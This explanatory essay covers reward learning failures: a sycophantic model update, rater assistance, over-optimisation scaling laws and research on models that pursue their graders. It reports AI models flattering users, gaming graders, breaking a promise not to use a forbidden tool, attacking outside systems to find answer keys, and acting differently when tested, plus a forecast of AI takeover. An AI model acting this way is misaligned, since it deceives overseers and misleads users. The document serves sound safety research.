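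The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. It finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The user trial was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings as the training, so a flattering model would pass if users rewarded flattery. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when test and trial results are good.

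Yudkowsky's dialogue about the satisfied programmer warned against making approval the target. His remedy was to compare people's statements with what later turned out to be true. This would expose flattery about facts but wouldn't help much with questions of taste or personal choice. Inverse reinforcement learning can't tell from a user's choices alone whether her liking for agreement is a mistake. Dewey's agent would gain nothing by flattering anyone if it knew how flattery distorts approval, but Dewey didn't explain how it could find out.

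### Help for the raters

If raters miss too much, developers can give them assistance. Wen and colleagues list four kinds: breaking a task into parts, generating test cases, having a model criticise an answer, and having two models debate it. Khan and colleagues found that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers, and McAleese and colleagues found that model critics helped people catch bugs.

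Even imperfect help could reverse the result in the desk robot example. Suppose an assistant looks in the bin and tells the rater whenever it finds a note there. If it finds 80 percent of the discarded notes, only about 19 percent of raters will still prefer the clip with the bare desk, and the fitted difference will change from −2.2 to about +1.5 in favour of keeping the note. Finding 45 percent would be just enough to change the sign.

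This calculation assumes that the assistant misses notes at random. A robot trained on the assisted ratings may learn which notes the assistant misses and throw away only those. Assistance therefore needs to be tested on the errors that remain after training against it. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies hadn't tested assistance on subtle, misleading errors, though Saunders and colleagues' work on critiques was an exception. Wen and colleagues didn't test any of the four methods themselves.

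The experiment included two weaker forms of help, a basic tool and more time, and neither was enough. The programming students could run the code on their own tests, but they still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs the model wrote after training. The task-specific reward for questions came from people who had judged arguments without a time limit, but the model trained on that reward misled people about as much as the one trained on general chat preferences.

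### Scores pushed too far

A reward model learns from a limited number of human judgements, so even if the raters are perfect, a policy that searches hard for high scores will find answers that the reward model overrates.

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation in 2022. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the large model. They then trained policies against the small models and tracked the large model's score. Both models' scores rose at first, but later the large model's score fell while the small model's kept rising.

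The curves follow simple formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the starting model. The true score R, relative to the starting model, is

R = d × (α − β × d) for picking the best of n answers

R = d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly the improvement wears off. Both depend on the method and the reward model. When the method is to pick the best of n answers, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

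Suppose the desk robot imagines n ways to clear the desk and carries out the one with the highest predicted reward, with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25. The true score is 0.83 with 10 plans and peaks at 1 with about 150. It falls to 0.66 with 60,000 plans and to 0 with about 24 million, which is no better than picking a plan at random. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

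They attributed α and β partly to different kinds of error. If the reward model's score is the true value plus random noise, choosing a high score partly selects for noise that happened to be high. When the noise varies as much as the true value, only half of an apparent gain is real. Such noise shrinks the gain but never reverses it. The reversal probably comes from answers unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were better in every comparison, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

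Larger reward models and more data both helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger policy didn't over-optimise more. Penalising the policy for drifting from the starting model worked no better than stopping the training early, though the researchers suspected that this depended on their settings. They also calculated, but hadn't tested, that collecting fresh comparisons in k rounds should add β × d × log k to the true score, so going from one round to two should help as much as going from two to four.

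Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ignoring constants, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases that improvement by only about 40 percent. The trend held when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. They recommend letting the policy drift further as the data grows, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of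 comparisons. Studies they cite found that combining several reward models reduces over-optimisation but does not eliminate it.

Yudkowsky foresaw over-optimisation clearly, since the tiny smiling figures he described to Hibbard are an extreme case of it. Dewey's agent would avoid it under ideal conditions. Aouad and colleagues' proof uses a reward model that gives each answer its correct average value given all the comparisons. The expected true reward of any policy then equals its expected score, so raising the score can't lower the true reward on average. Dewey's weighted average over utility functions has the same property if the starting probabilities are right. An ordinary reward network doesn't guarantee this, and nobody knows how to supply the right starting probabilities for human values.

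All of these experiments except the one on direct methods used a reward model in place of people, and none measured the raters' mistakes. Stopping at the top of the curve maximises the raters' approval, so even a perfectly tuned robot would still throw the note away if its raters saw only the desk.

### Models that pursue the grader

Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could deliberately manipulate the reward model. Since then, researchers have found models that reason explicitly about what a grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that was supposed to produce a random odd number but answered 4 after a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers.

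Højmark and colleagues wanted to measure this tendency without relying on what a model writes in its reasoning. For the desk robot, their method would work as follows:

1. Train one copy of the robot on invented documents in which the grader rewards bare desks and the programmer wants her notes kept.
2. Train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Subtract the share of notes that the second copy throws away from the share that the first throws away.

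If the first copy throws away 80 percent of the notes and the second throws away 30 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A robot that followed the programmer would have a negative gap. Using opposite preferences matters because a robot might otherwise throw notes away just because the documents mentioned doing so.

The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On harmless choices of coding style, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. In a second test, a model promised its supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without that tool. For the late version, keeping the promise depended much more on whether the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty.

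To check the method, they measured models that other researchers had trained to exploit their graders. One of these had a gap of 86 points on a coding style, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The method seems to detect what it should, although it requires retraining copies of the model.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that models which learned to exploit their graders could go on to misbehave more widely. Since then, simulated security tests have shown that a large model trained on exploitable tasks may attack outside computer systems to find an answer key, yet behave well when its work does not seem to be graded. After security incidents involving its own models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. It is repairing or removing training tasks that reward bad behaviour, but says that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as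 models advance.

Both Yudkowsky and Dewey predicted that a system trained on rewards would pursue the source of those rewards. Dewey proposed replacing rewards with a utility function, which would work if designers could install one that gives no credit for fooling a grader. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned a high score rather than installing such a function, and a robot that cares about notes behaves exactly like one that cares about the grader as long as the grader is right. Classical inverse reinforcement learning doesn't address the problem, because it assumes that the machine will faithfully optimise the reward function it infers.

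Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on human comparisons, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him explaining that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people would be powerless to stop them. The worry, according to Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*, is that training rewards high scores instead of real help and that models are learning to game the grading. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports that Christiano also said models can notice a test and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. According to Patel's summary, he hopes that AI systems will themselves find a solution while they are rapidly improving.

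One can accept this account of training and still doubt the forecast. A model that wants only a good score on its current task has no obvious reason to seek lasting power, and tests of the large model trained on exploitable tasks found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself. But a model might please its grader to avoid modification or gain influence later, and Højmark and colleagues' measure can't distinguish between these motives. They recommend checking models during training as well as afterwards, because a model that pursues its grader's approval may do well on tests designed to catch it.
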